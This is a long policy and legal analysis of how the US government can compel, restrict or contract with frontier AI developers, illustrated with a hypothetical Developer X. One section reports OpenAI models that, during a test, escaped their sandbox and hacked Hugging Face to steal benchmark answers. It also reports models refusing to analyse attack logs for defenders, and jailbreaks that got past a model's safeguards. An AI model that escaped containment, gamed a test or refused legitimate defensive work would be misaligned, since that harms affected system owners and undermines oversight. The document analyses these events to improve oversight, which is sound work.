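The Act also excludes employment contracts from the priority and acceptance powers. Officials could order X to retrain its model, but the order would not stop X's engineers from resigning. If only a few people knew how to do the work and they all left, X could truthfully tell the government that it could no longer carry out the order.

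The closest analogy is Apple's dispute with the FBI. After a 2015 terrorist attack in San Bernardino, the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software that would help it guess the passcode of an attacker's iPhone. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to help, but the FBI dropped the case in March 2016 after finding another way into the phone. In a New York case, a magistrate judge refused a similar request, concluding that the government wanted a power "that Congress chose not to confer".

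Those cases arose under the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger case under the DPA, because Congress wrote it to compel companies. But courts could still refuse to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

Whether the First Amendment limits such orders is an open question. If training choices resemble an editor's choices, an order to reverse them could force the developer to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle goes. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, the developer would have a stronger speech claim against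 an order telling it how to train a model than against an order to hand over the finished weights.

Developer X plans to give CAISI a version with reduced safeguards. A government lawyer could later cite this as a precedent to argue that X supplies such versions. X's testing agreement should therefore state that the version is a research sample, available only for the test, and that X does not offer it for sale.

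### Handing over the weights

An order for the weights themselves would be the most severe. With a full copy, the government could run the model, retrain it and ignore any limits the company wanted.

Government lawyers would argue that weights are "materials", which the Act defines to include products and some technical information. They could also cite companies that install models on classified networks, since those companies already deliver a working copy. But the right to run a model on a secure server does not necessarily include the right to extract or change its weights. A developer that sells only online access does not supply its weights.

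The Act's history also weakens the government's case. The original Act had a title that let the President requisition equipment, supplies and materials with compensation. Congress let that title expire in 1953, which suggests that the powers it kept do not include seizure. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, showing that wartime need does not make up for missing authority. An order to hand over a company's most valuable asset would also be an obvious candidate for the major questions doctrine.

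X would have a second claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires fair payment when the government takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. The government would reply that X still has its own copy and has lost only a sale.

The government and X would disagree widely about the price. The government might offer an amount similar to what the Pentagon agreed to pay earlier in the invented example, $48 million for a year's service to 20,000 users. X, worth $40 billion, would point to the risk that someone steals the government's copy. If the transfer raised the chance of theft by 5 percentage points, and a theft would halve X's value, the expected loss would be $1 billion.

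Courts normally don't block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards, so winning a takings claim would get X money but wouldn't keep its weights secret. To protect the weights, X should argue above all that Congress never authorized the order, because a court can stop an unauthorized order before X complies.

### Complying under protest

A company that simply ignores an order takes a large risk, since willful disobedience is a crime with the same maximum penalties as refusing to answer a DPA survey. Bullock told Rozenshtein that the most likely course is to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that courts can sometimes grant within days. Developer X would take these steps:

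1. X checks who signed the order, which power it relies on, whether the DPA is still in force and when the order ends. Every allocation order needs an end date.
2. X sends any grounds for refusal in writing, within the 15 working days allowed for an ordinary rated order.
3. X asks Commerce for an exception. Unless Commerce grants temporary relief, X still has to obey while it waits.
4. X tells the government in writing that it is complying under protest and is not giving up its rights.
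5. X sues in federal district court and asks for a restraining order, then for a preliminary injunction to last until the judge decides the case.

To get a restraining order, X must show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair. Compliance under protest works well only if the company can undo what it did.

| Demand | What X can do during the lawsuit | What a win would restore |
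|---|---|---|
| Faster access | Serve the military and charge the usual price | Its freedom to schedule its customers |
| No contractual limits | Deliver the model and state that its limits still apply | The limits, but only for future use |
| Retraining | Start with preparation, and keep any new version on its own machines | Nearly everything, if it deletes the new version |
| Weights | Offer to deposit an encrypted copy with a neutral party and keep the key | Nothing certain once the government has the key |

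X therefore needs the court to act fastest on the weights. A judge with only a few days to rule may hesitate to overrule the Pentagon on an urgent military need, so the deposit is worth offering even though officials may refuse it. It lets the judge protect both sides without immediately deciding whether to overrule the Pentagon.

Baker lists other claims a company might bring, including that officials interpreted "national defense" too broadly, that they conducted an unreasonable search, and that the power has lapsed through disuse. A military order would usually satisfy the national defense requirement, and a search claim fits an inspection better than a purchase. The disuse claim would probably fail because Congress has renewed the Act so many times.

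### When a threat is enough

Baker observes that merely having a power can give the government "sufficient leverage" to get results through consultation. His example is the Biden administration, which got most of what it wanted for its vaccine program by talking to companies and giving some contracts priority, without using the full allocation power.

The threat of an order could work well on many AI developers. The government doesn't have to defend a threat in court, while the company has to weigh criminal penalties, nervous investors and an uncertain lawsuit. The law firm Jones Walker sees the February threat as an attempt to avoid both unreliable voluntary cooperation and slow litigation like the FBI's with Apple.

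The February threat failed, however, and Anthropic refused two days later. Before the ultimatum, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work, so their agreement doesn't show that the DPA threat persuaded anyone.

The threat also caused problems for the government. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for it. The Act needs that support because Congress has to keep renewing it, and H.R. 7688, the pending rewrite, would limit Title I to declared emergencies. In court, the threat became evidence against the designation. The judge found it hard to believe that Hegseth saw Anthropic as a likely saboteur when, days earlier,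 he had proposed to treat the company as essential to national security.

The Act also shields companies from damages when they obey an order, but it does not clearly protect a developer that gives in to a threat. The meatpacker Tyson ran into a similar problem after Trump invoked the Act in April 2020 to keep meat plants open. When workers' families sued over Covid-19 deaths, Tyson argued that it had acted under federal direction, but two federal appeals courts disagreed.

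If an official threatened Developer X with an order to supply, the company should ask for the demand in writing, specifying the statute, the exact product and an end date. Officials with a real need and a sound legal basis could answer in a day or two. A refusal would be some evidence that they were less likely to issue the order.

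## Restricting a developer through export licenses and procurement exclusion

In 2026 the government used two powers against Anthropic, though it never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) on the company. In March the Pentagon formally excluded Anthropic's products from military systems as a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department required an export license before any foreign national could access the company's newest models. An excluded developer loses government business, but an export license requirement can cut off every customer's access to a model within hours.

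### How an "is informed" letter works

Most export controls apply to everyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists an item or a destination, and each exporter checks whether it needs a license. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a license for a particular item or transaction. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter, warn the company or hear its objections first. HSF Kramer notes that BIS sent Nvidia such letters as recently as 2025 about chips for China.

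Commerce can impose the license requirement alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). Those three departments do review license applications, so a company can need them and Commerce to agree before it gets a license.

Export rules cover employees as well as goods, because an engineer who has studied secret source code can take that knowledge home without shipping anything. The rules treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign persons.

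The penalties are much heavier than under the DPA. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. For each violation, BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000, before inflation adjustments, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If BIS counted each foreign user as a separate violation, a developer with 1,000 foreign users could face $300 million in penalties.

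Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that act. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defending computer systems, and released Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

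At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a license "until further notice" before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including deemed exports. The requirement covered every country and Anthropic's foreign staff.

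*U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (Cyber Security News, 2026) identifies two powers that Lutnick relied on. A BIS regulation lets the bureau require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence user. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies. An expert quoted by Reuters said the department had never used that second power before. Lutnick named the military-intelligence risk but gave no facts to support it.

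Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, Americans included.

The law probably did not require so much. Export-control experts told Reuters that companies usually offer AI models through remote access, which the regulations do not control. On that view, Anthropic could not send the weights abroad or show them to a foreign employee, but it could still let users in Toronto query the model. The government could reply that its power over emerging technologies lets it create a new kind of control. Anthropic negotiated, so it never got a ruling. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access, but Commerce lifted the controls within days, which probably left the court little to decide.

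### The disputed evidence

The dispute began when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On June 12, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

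Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the Amazon report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, because the comparison covered only the flaws in that report.

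The government's case is harder to judge because officials have published little of it. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But the person close to the company told Reuters the administration had contacted Anthropic on Friday. If that was the first contact, the company had only hours to respond.

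Kessler testified that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that does these evaluations. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true if CAISI thought the underlying model was dangerous but its safeguards were good. The decision would then have depended on how likely the safeguards were to fail, and officials have not released an estimate of that.

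An export license was also an odd remedy for this flaw, since an American criminal could have used the same technique. Everyone lost access after the letter only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship. After another such letter, it might be able to keep a flawed model running for anyone who appeared to be American.

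### How the controls ended

The controls lasted 18 days, and Lutnick lifted them in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to the letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On June 30 he told the company it no longer needed a license for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

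Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Besides the early access, reporting and computing power described earlier, the company promised to let officials test its safeguards before release, assign staff to work with them, and send them its threat reports before publication. It also promised to work toward a voluntary industry-wide standard.

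The most useful product of the episode may be a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. With a published threshold on such a scale, a developer would know when to expect a letter. CAISI should set that threshold, because the companies drafting the scale have an interest in a high one.

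In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce whether it had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic had to do to end the controls. On August 3, five Democratic senators asked similar questions, including how a company could challenge a restriction, and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

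The administration does not appear to have published a reply to the senators or a general rule on exporting models. Kessler had addressed some of the same points in July, when he said he expected the government to write more rules on model releases but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". No second letter to an AI developer has become public. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop.

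### Two supply-chain laws

The Pentagon used two laws to exclude Anthropic. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons. The law defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which other measures he considered. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the department's intelligence chief.

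The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 could reach every federal contract, according to Lawfare. Its definition of supply chain risk is broader, covering manipulation of a product by "any person". It requires similar findings and normally gives the supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but an agency head can delay the notice for urgent national security reasons.

Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025. Anthropic was the first American company to receive such a designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

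### The designation and the lawsuits

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation on February 27, before anyone had written the required findings. He also told every military contractor to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, an order that government lawyers later conceded had no statutory basis. The four-page risk memo is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. Anthropic received his letters on March 4 but did not receive the determination under the 2018 act until March 19, according to its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026).

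Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because Congress sends challenges under the 2018 act directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The older law went to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. Besides finding retaliation against the company's speech, she gave these reasons:

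- **Definition.** Congress was worried about covert sabotage, and Anthropic had openly disagreed about contract terms.
- **Less intrusive measures.** Hegseth declared that none were available, but nothing in the record discussed any.
- **Risk assessment.** Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead of the intelligence chief. The day after the designation, he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.
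- **Fair process.** An American company was entitled to notice and a chance to reply, since the government had shown no urgency.

The government first argued that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. When the evidence showed that the company had no access to the military's copies, government lawyers argued instead that it might corrupt a future version and that its hostility in the press made it untrustworthy. The judge treated the change as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

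The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to that concern. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances during an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer replied at the May argument that the Pentagon could simply stop buying a model it didn't like.

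On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block military uses (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

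The rulings may differ partly because the 2018 act is worded more broadly and does not require the government to show that Anthropic is an adversary. But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution, and the appeals court found that Hegseth had not exceeded constitutional limits. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 act.

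The majority was right that a customer can't fully inspect a model and so has to trust whoever trains the next version, but this is true of every developer. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement leaves OpenAI in charge of the safety software, which gives it more practical ability to interfere than Anthropic had. Anthropic differed mainly in openly refusing the Pentagon's terms. If the ruling stands, developers have a reason to negotiate limits quietly, and the public will learn less about how the military uses AI.

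A designation affects more business than it legally restricts. The Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing Pentagon software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Yet more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company warned that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

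### How both compare with an agreement

The negotiated column in this table assumes a testing agreement like the one drafted earlier for Developer X.

| | Export letter | Supply-chain exclusion | Negotiated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 90 minutes in June | Days to impose; up to 180 days to remove the products | Weeks to sign |
| Criteria | "Unacceptable risk"; no published test for models | Written findings under either law | Whatever the two sides define |
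| Notice | None | 30 days to respond under the 2018 act, unless the agency head delays it | Built into the terms |
| Review | Narrow, and mostly on legal authority | Courts, which took almost six months or more to rule fully | Mainly renegotiation |
| Exit | Another letter from Commerce | Reconsideration by the agency, or a court ruling | Notice by either side |

The exclusion laws prescribe better procedures, but in Anthropic's case officials wrote the findings after Hegseth had announced the result. The export letter involved almost no procedure, but its restrictions ended much sooner because Commerce wanted something Anthropic could supply. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop limits the company considered essential, so the two sides had less room to compromise.

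### An export letter to Developer X

Suppose a hypothetical company, Developer X, plans to offer its new model to trusted partners in September and receives a letter like Lutnick's in August. No customer loses service, because X has not released the model, but X must decide that evening which of its 1,000 foreign nationals can keep working on it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Foreign nationals | People | Does the letter cover them? | What X does |
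|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum | 350 | Probably not | Restores access after checking records |
| Visa holders who can see weights, training code or technical details | 200 | Yes | Suspends access and applies for licenses |
| Visa holders who only use the model through an interface | 250 | Unclear | Suspends access until BIS answers in writing |
| Visa holders who don't work with the model | 200 | Only if colleagues share technical details | Keeps them out of the relevant meetings |

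X loses the work of 450 people on the model, possibly including some it needs most. If the letter followed a flaw in X's biology filter, and a Canadian on a visa had built that filter, X would need a license before that person could help fix it. Commerce should exempt staff who are fixing the problem, provided they work at X's offices on monitored machines.

Licenses would probably come too late for X. Departments that disagree can take up to 90 days to settle an application or send it to the President, while Anthropic negotiated an end to its restrictions in 18 days. X would therefore have good reason to offer commitments in return for withdrawal of the restrictions, which gives Commerce a strong negotiating position.

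To prepare for this, X should record each employee's status under the export rules and be able to switch off access by group, so that one letter doesn't stop everyone's work. It should keep these records separate from hiring decisions. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens. If X had customers, it would also need to check their nationality, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises.

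### Does the threat make voluntary testing compulsory?

Spencer Fane's lawyers argue that the June letter made the voluntary review framework "coercive in practice". The best evidence for this is Kessler's testimony. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in Trump's June order. At the government's request, OpenAI had by then limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers. Reports of that request appeared on June 25, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force.

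This claim calls for caution. OpenAI may have had its own worries about the model, and no public evidence shows that it agreed because it feared a letter. Anthropic had also taken part in testing before officials imposed the controls, so they were not punishing a refusal to be tested. But Kessler publicly linked the two, and a developer's lawyers have to take that link seriously.

Defenders of the power reply that the government needs an emergency stop. A jailbreak can spread online within hours, and attackers could use it while officials waited out a notice period. The senators who demanded criteria in August also cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as proof that the government "cannot be passive". Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set by statute.

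This reply justifies acting first, but not leaving a company without reasons or a deadline. Congress could let Commerce suspend any model for 14 days, for all users, not only foreign ones, if it gave the developer its evidence within 48 hours. A court would have to approve any extension. Under this rule, the controls on Anthropic would have expired on June 26, four days before Lutnick lifted them, unless a judge had reviewed the evidence and extended them. Developers that had already given CAISI their models could use its test results to oppose an extension, which would give developers a reason to join the voluntary review.

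## Moving between modes and back

Anthropic spent 18 days in June 2026 negotiating an end to its export controls because nobody had defined in advance how they would end. Marsh observes in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that people often propose new institutions for developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) with little discussion of how to enter or leave them. The same gap exists in smaller arrangements, such as a testing agreement that grows into a security program and then a military purchase.

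### Designing an agreement that can change

Officials and a developer can settle five points while relations are calm:

1. **Triggers.** They list the events that start a change. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government-run AI project require reports at regular intervals, after a set increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model shows a listed capability. The reporting threshold should be well below the level at which anyone would halt work.
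2. **Decisions.** One named official decides by a deadline, such as 72 hours. The office that would benefit from a change should not decide alone.
3. **The next instrument.** The parties draft it before they need it. Clearances can take eight months, and Georgetown University's CSET thinks that even developing the option to protect some weights from hostile states could take years.
4. **An end date.** Each change lapses unless the people who approved it sign a new decision with reasons.
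5. **The way down.** The parties write down what each side deletes, keeps and pays for, and which earlier arrangement they return to.

Reports tied to effective compute come more often when progress speeds up. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety framework called for new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, evaluations would be due about every 3.6, 7.2 and 9.3 months, respectively. If progress then ran twice as fast, those intervals would halve, while the schedule for a quarterly report would not change.

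Officials should need stronger evidence for a more expensive response. Suppose a two-week delay would cost Developer X, the invented company, $20 million, and a dangerous flaw would cost the public $2 billion. An extra test that took two weeks would be worth it if it had more than a 1 percent chance of preventing the harm. A six-month halt would cost about $260 million, so its chance of preventing the harm would have to be above 13 percent. A report that indicated a chance between 1 and 13 percent would therefore justify the test but not the halt.

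### Models that broke out of a test

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the best available case for checking a trigger. OpenAI (2026) explains that it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. The test machines could connect to the outside only through a service that supplied software packages.

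The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Using stolen credentials and more such flaws, they ran code on its servers and took solutions from its production database. They also got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and reported it to the police, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

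The event strengthens the case for testing internal models, since OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. It is also a reason to harden systems so that they contain the developer's own model, as OpenAI needed to do here. Security plans can neglect this kind of hardening. RAND's levels, for example, are mainly about preventing theft.

When a duty to report begins matters as much as how the event is defined. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) relays a report that the company waited ten days before identifying its models as the cause. OpenAI also acknowledged that some earlier signs of unauthorized behavior should have prompted a faster response, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026). A duty to report once an investigation is complete would have allowed the same delay. The duty should instead begin when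 staff see a connection they can't explain.

People disagree about how alarming the incident was. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI describes its models as fixated on a narrow testing goal. On this reading, the company mainly needs a better test environment. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the incident as evidence that AI can evade human control. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a developer to throttle or shut down a model.

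The bill shows that a trigger can easily miss the events it is meant to cover. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting duty covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it would not have covered this intrusion. The exemption is understandable, since testers provoke bad behavior on purpose, but it should end when a model reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test. The model's intentions shouldn't matter, because the owner suffers the same intrusion regardless.

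The incident also supports a limited form of acceleration. James reports that Anthropic's models refused to analyze the attack logs, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) sees this as strong evidence that unequal access to models hurts defenders. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access through its program for trusted security users. Officials could arrange in advance for companies to get such access when they are attacked, without speeding up anyone's training.

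### An estimate that progress has doubled

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from August to October 2026. About two and a half full-time staff there conducted some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can grade, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

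In the main measurement, scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate after October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, the details could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible reason to withhold them from competitors but a poor one to withhold them from officials, who could read them at Anthropic's offices under a CRADA or a DPA survey.

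A trigger set at exactly "twice as fast" would work badly. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2 and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that assesses itself has a strong incentive to report a figure just under the threshold. The trigger should therefore use an outside assessor's range, and the response should start with closer monitoring because that imposes little burden.

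Others could read the same estimate as an argument for hardening, since research secrets are worth more to a thief when progress is fast. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Skeptics can answer that the finding concerns tasks with clear answers, and that METR's figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer.

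Officials can't leave all of this to outside evaluators, though. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both support independent evaluators inside developers. An agreement should therefore give the evaluator a fixed term of access and require the company to tell CAISI if it withdraws any of that access.

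### A stolen model and a rival's advance

No confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights appears to be public, so this trigger can only be tested on a hypothetical case. A theft would be a reason for hardening, because until the developer repaired its network, the next model would be as easy to steal as the last. Some officials would still prefer acceleration, on the grounds that the thief had caught up and the United States needed a new lead.

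Waiting for confirmation of a theft would also waste months, because the developer still has its own copy of the weights afterward and the best evidence of who took them may be classified. An attempted theft is a better trigger because the developer can often see one in its own logs. The developer can't produce SL4 protection on demand, but it can start quick measures such as cutting the number of people who can read the weights.

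The rise of a foreign rival is the hardest trigger to define. Officials can test released Chinese models, but they depend on intelligence agencies for anything secret and on American developers to interpret much of the evidence. Those developers benefit if officials decide to speed up their work.

Marsh doubts that racing is the right response even if the threat is real. The United States might sabotage a rival or hand power to AI systems it can't control, and China might escalate toward war in response. Marsh thinks an agreement with China to slow down would be much safer, and that it should start with each side disclosing its AI progress and verifying the other's large data centers. But Marsh admits that a stronger American position could push China to negotiate, so it is unclear whether acceleration makes a deal more or less likely.

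A rival's advance could therefore lead first to monitoring. Marsh suggests using the DPA's information power to compile a registry of AI chips in the United States, which would be useful in either a race or a deal. Acceleration should require a more specific reason, such as a military unit needing a particular service by a particular date.

Developer X's agreement could include these invented terms:

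| Event | Evidence | Who decides | Response | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches an outside computer without permission | X reports any unexplained connection within 24 hours | CAISI's director | Network limits and observed containment tests | After two clean tests |
| Progress speeds up | An outside assessor gives a range every six months | CAISI's director, if the top of the range reaches 2 | Quarterly tests; officials read the unredacted evidence at X | After two ranges entirely below 2 |
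| Someone tries to copy the weights | X reports the attempt within 24 hours, successful or not | NIST and X together | A security annex drafted in advance | After 12 months |
| A rival catches up | Agencies describe the military need in writing | A Pentagon acquisition official, after reports from CAISI and a red team | One purchase for that need | On a fixed date, with one short extension |

### Eighteen months with Developer X

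This scenario reuses terms drafted for X in earlier sections but runs on its own calendar. The events, dates and sums are invented.

| Months | Step | Instrument and signatures | Time to arrange | Money | What survives termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Monitoring | A CRADA, signed by NIST's laboratory director and X | Six weeks | $125,000 a month for six CAISI testers; nothing for X | Confidentiality duties; protection of joint results for up to five years |
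| 5–12 | Hardening | A CRADA annex with the same signatures; a red-team agreement signed by the testing agency, X and its cloud provider | Four days for the annex; five months for the red team | $2 million from the government; about $1.7 million a month from X | Cleared employees' secrecy duties; X's access limits, if X keeps them |
| 13–15 | Limited acceleration | A prototype OT, signed by a Pentagon agreements officer and X; a priority rating approved by Commerce | Two months for the OT; five for the servers | $20 million to install the model; $4 million a month to run it | Possible government audit for three years; limits on use of any remaining copy |
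| 16–17 | Failed return | An extension, signed by a senior Pentagon official and X, with a copy to Congress | One week | $8 million | Nothing new |
| 18 | Return to monitoring | The original CRADA; network officials certify that they have deleted the model | Two weeks | $125,000 a month | The duties above |

**Monitoring.** CAISI tests the unreleased model on X's machines and reads the logs. It also sponsors X for a facility clearance in month 1, although X's engineers don't yet need access to classified information. The clearances arrive in month 9, but would have arrived in month 13 if CAISI had waited for a crisis.

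**Hardening.** In month 5 an intruder uses a contractor's stolen login to copy 60 gigabytes of X's two-terabyte weights file, or 3 percent, before staff cut the connection. X tells Homeland Security and CAISI the same day. Four days later X and the government sign the prepared annex, and X starts cutting the number of people who can read the weights from 600 to 40. In month 11 a government red team obtains a copy of the weights through a backup system. X closes the gap and passes a second test in month 12.

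**Acceleration.** In month 6, a military cyber defense command asks to use X's model to find flaws in the command's software. The Pentagon signs an OT agreement in month 8 and sponsors a priority rating for 64 servers. The installation money again depends on the red-team test, so a second failure in month 12 would have stopped the project. The servers arrive in month 13, and 20,000 people begin using the model a month later.

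Company X's service to the command is due to end after month 15, when another company's model should replace X's. But the command, whose staff have built X's model into their daily work, did not request security approval for the replacement until month 15, and approval takes two months. The other transaction agreement allows one 60-day extension, for existing users only. Without that clause, X could have faced an open-ended extension or a Defense Production Act order to keep serving the command.

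The extension covers the command during the delay, but the delay was avoidable. The Pentagon should have started approving the replacement the day X's service began, and the OT should have made that a condition of the first service payment.

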